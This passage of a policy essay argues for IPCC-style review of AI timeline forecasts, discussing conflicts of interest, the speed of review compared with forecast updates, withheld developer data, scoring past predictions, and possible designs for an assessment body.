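A review would also require people to declare their interests. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, cites the IPCC's published conflict-of-interest policy as one reason people trust the IPCC. The *International AI Safety Report* names the companies that reviewed it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the list does not show which of them commented on the speed of AI research or what they wanted to change. Forecasters without shares in an AI company can also have conflicts, since many depend on a few funders or made their reputations by predicting a particular date. Declared interests would help the other reviewers decide which assumptions to check first, and needn't disqualify anyone.

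Reviewers could also keep the ranges attached to the dates. In METR's pilot study, the two groups' figures were 20% and 8%, and averaging them gives 14%, which neither group gave. Reviewers should report both figures and examine why specialists and generalists disagree. They could print each timeline forecast's milestone definition, median, and 10% and 90% dates in one row, so that a speechwriter could not easily copy the year without seeing the rest.

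The last benefit is probably the easiest to provide. An assessment body could keep a list of the committees and ministries that had received a forecast and write to them when the forecast changed. After the November update, it would have sent the senators who had heard Kokotajlo testify a letter with his new date and the reasons for it.

### The speed test

The most obvious objection to reviewing forecasts is that a reviewed forecast would be out of date before anyone could read it. The IPCC's 2021 report and the AI Futures Project's updates allow a fairly direct test of this objection.

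| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's August update to its November update, 2026 | Under 13 weeks |
| IPCC's first expert review | 8 weeks |
| IPCC's three reviews added together | 28 weeks |
| IPCC's closing date for papers to approval | Almost 27 weeks |
| Start of the IPCC's first review to approval | 27 months |

Only one IPCC review would fit between the two updates, leaving about five weeks for writing, answering comments and editing. A panel that stopped taking evidence in August 2026 and then worked at the IPCC's pace would publish in February or March 2027. After Lifland and colleagues adjusted their model to match METR's result, its median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, so the assessment could appear after the event it was meant to forecast.

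This rules out the full IPCC procedure for reviewing current dates. It is a weaker argument against reviewing the models behind them, which change more slowly. The November forecast moved because of one new measurement, while the definition of a superhuman AI researcher stayed the same. If reviewers had finished assessing the model in August, their review would still have been useful in November. They could have asked beforehand which results would move the forecast most, and whether the model's low probability for the speed-up that METR then found was justified.

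Mistakes in the models can also last much longer than a review takes. About five years passed before anyone publicly compared Cotra's estimated rate of algorithmic progress with better data, more than twice the 27 months an IPCC review takes.

A review of one AI timeline model should also take much less time than a climate assessment. The IPCC had to cover thousands of publications, while titotal needed only 11 weeks of spare time to critique the *AI 2027* timeline model in detail. Two or three paid reviewers could probably do as much within three months. A panel could review each model's structure once a year and issue a short note when an important new result appeared. Bengio's note about o3 was an early example.

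Annual reports still go out of date quickly, even when they are written fast. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 AI could complete software tasks up to 2.5 hours long with a 50% success rate. Within weeks of publication, METR estimated about 12 hours for the newest Claude model, though with a very wide margin of error. At the report's seven-month doubling time, that increase would have taken about 16 months. Any assessment of AI forecasts would therefore need to date every number and set a rule for when to replace it.

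### Secret data and unscored predictions

Reviewers cannot check evidence that developers withhold. The UN panel described an "information asymmetry" in which governments mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. For example, METR's study of Anthropic, the main evidence for the November forecast, was redacted.

An assessment could partly address this problem by grading its confidence, as the IPCC does. Reviewers could write, with low or medium confidence, that AI had probably made Anthropic's progress much faster, and explain that the grade was limited because outsiders could not examine the evidence. A company that wanted a higher grade would then have a reason to release more data. Grading is the best reply available, but it leaves the evidence secret. Reviewers could judge the evidence for themselves only if they had access under a confidentiality agreement or if the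 law required the company to disclose it.

Another complaint is that assessors have no track record to score. AI has not yet taken over AI research, so they cannot yet check a forecaster's date for it.

Forecasts of narrower milestones can be scored, though, and some already look poor. Bengio and colleagues cited a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. The UN panel reported a leading score of 88% in 2026, on a set that includes much harder problems. An error of about four years in one median forecast does not discredit the method, but it is a good reason to ask whether the same experts' other dates are too late.

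Reviewers can also compare what a model implies about past years with what happened, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* timeline model. These tests can expose a bad model, but they are weaker evidence that a model will be right about takeoff. A model could predict time horizons well for five years and still be wrong about what happens when AI does most of the research. An assessment should therefore grade confidence in a model's timeline and takeoff forecasts separately, even if both come from the same code.

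### Extremes and governments

Another objection is that consensus leaves out extreme outcomes, as it did in the IPCC's 2007 range for sea level. The AI assessments so far have included them. Hobbs and colleagues kept both a plateau and superintelligence, and the UN panel warned of "catastrophic outcomes", but neither stated how probable these extremes were.

Giving probabilities would bring the danger back, because 40 people asked to agree on one probability that AI will take over AI research by 2028 might well compromise on a number that few of them believed. They could avoid this by each writing down an estimate before the discussion and publishing all the estimates, with reasons from the people who gave the highest and lowest. If five of the 40 gave 70% while most gave less than 10%, a government should know that. The IPCC's later approach to sea level also helps, since it lets authors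 describe a dangerous outcome in the summary and label it "low confidence".

Governments are a harder problem because the United States and China each treat AI as a source of power over the other, which would give an official approving a summary reasons to edit it. A government that wanted money for a national AI project might prefer an early date, while one that wanted to avoid regulation might prefer a late or vague one. Either could shift the summary through small changes of wording, as countries have done in IPCC sessions.

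It would be best to leave out the approval session. Governments could nominate experts and send written comments, and the authors could publish every comment with their reply. A country that asked for a later forecast date would have to do so in public. The text would carry less authority than one governments had approved, but approval does not guarantee commitment. The United States approved the IPCC's summary in 2021 and ordered its own withdrawal from the panel less than five years later.

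Governments can also limit an assessment by restricting its scope at the outset. The General Assembly confined the UN panel to the non-military domain, but much of the American case for racing towards AGI concerns military uses of AI. The panel can report how fast AI is improving, but it cannot tell a defence minister whether a six-month lead over a rival would provide a decisive military advantage. A separate expert group would have to take on that question, since no rule about editing would widen the panel's scope.

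### Three designs

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, proposed in 2024 to split the work between a broad UN process and a faster report by independent experts. Something close to this now exists. The UN panel has a wide membership and a link to governments, as the IPCC does, and gives countries outside the main AI powers a place in the discussion. The *International AI Safety Report* provides an IPCC-style synthesis of research, focused on the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its second edition, partly to avoid repeating the UN's work. But neither process includes a review of forecasts. The expert report is the better place for one because it already has a section on 2030 and is regularly updated.

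Bommasani thinks synthesis is only the second of three steps. Researchers first produce evidence, somebody then synthesizes it, and scientists finally agree on what it means for policy. The last step has no established process, and he wants the NeurIPS conference to provide one. NeurIPS is the leading annual meeting of AI researchers, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so its conclusions would carry weight in the field. Scientists there would do one part of the IPCC's work, arguing until they agree or can state exactly how they disagree. He wrote the proposal before the UN panel existed and later doubted that the panel's role was secure, given President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025.

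Bommasani's main difficulty is the AI industry, which helps pay for NeurIPS and employs many of its attendees. He believes the conference can manage these conflicts of interest much as it does when reviewing papers. That works for a single paper, because an editor can find another reviewer. It is harder when the question is how soon AI companies will automate research and a large share of the experts work for those companies. Timeline forecasts also depend on economics and forecasting skill, and a machine learning conference has no special expertise in either. NeurIPS would be a good place to settle narrower technical questions that the forecasts depend on, such as how quickly algorithms are improving.

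Participants at a 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling discussed an independent assessment body. With a permanent staff, it could run shared experiments like those in climate modelling, testing each timeline and takeoff model with the same present speed-up from AI, the same growth in computing and the same definition of the final milestone. Much of the code is already public, and a small team could begin without a treaty or access to companies' secrets.

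This would supply the comparison that the IPCC relies on, but not the IPCC's authority. Someone would still have to judge the results, and the staff could leave that to the *International AI Safety Report*. The body's independence would depend on its funding. Money from AI companies would raise the same doubts as at NeurIPS, and money from the philanthropists who paid for the first timeline models would raise different ones. Several governments could share the cost, under a rule that none of them sees the results before publication.
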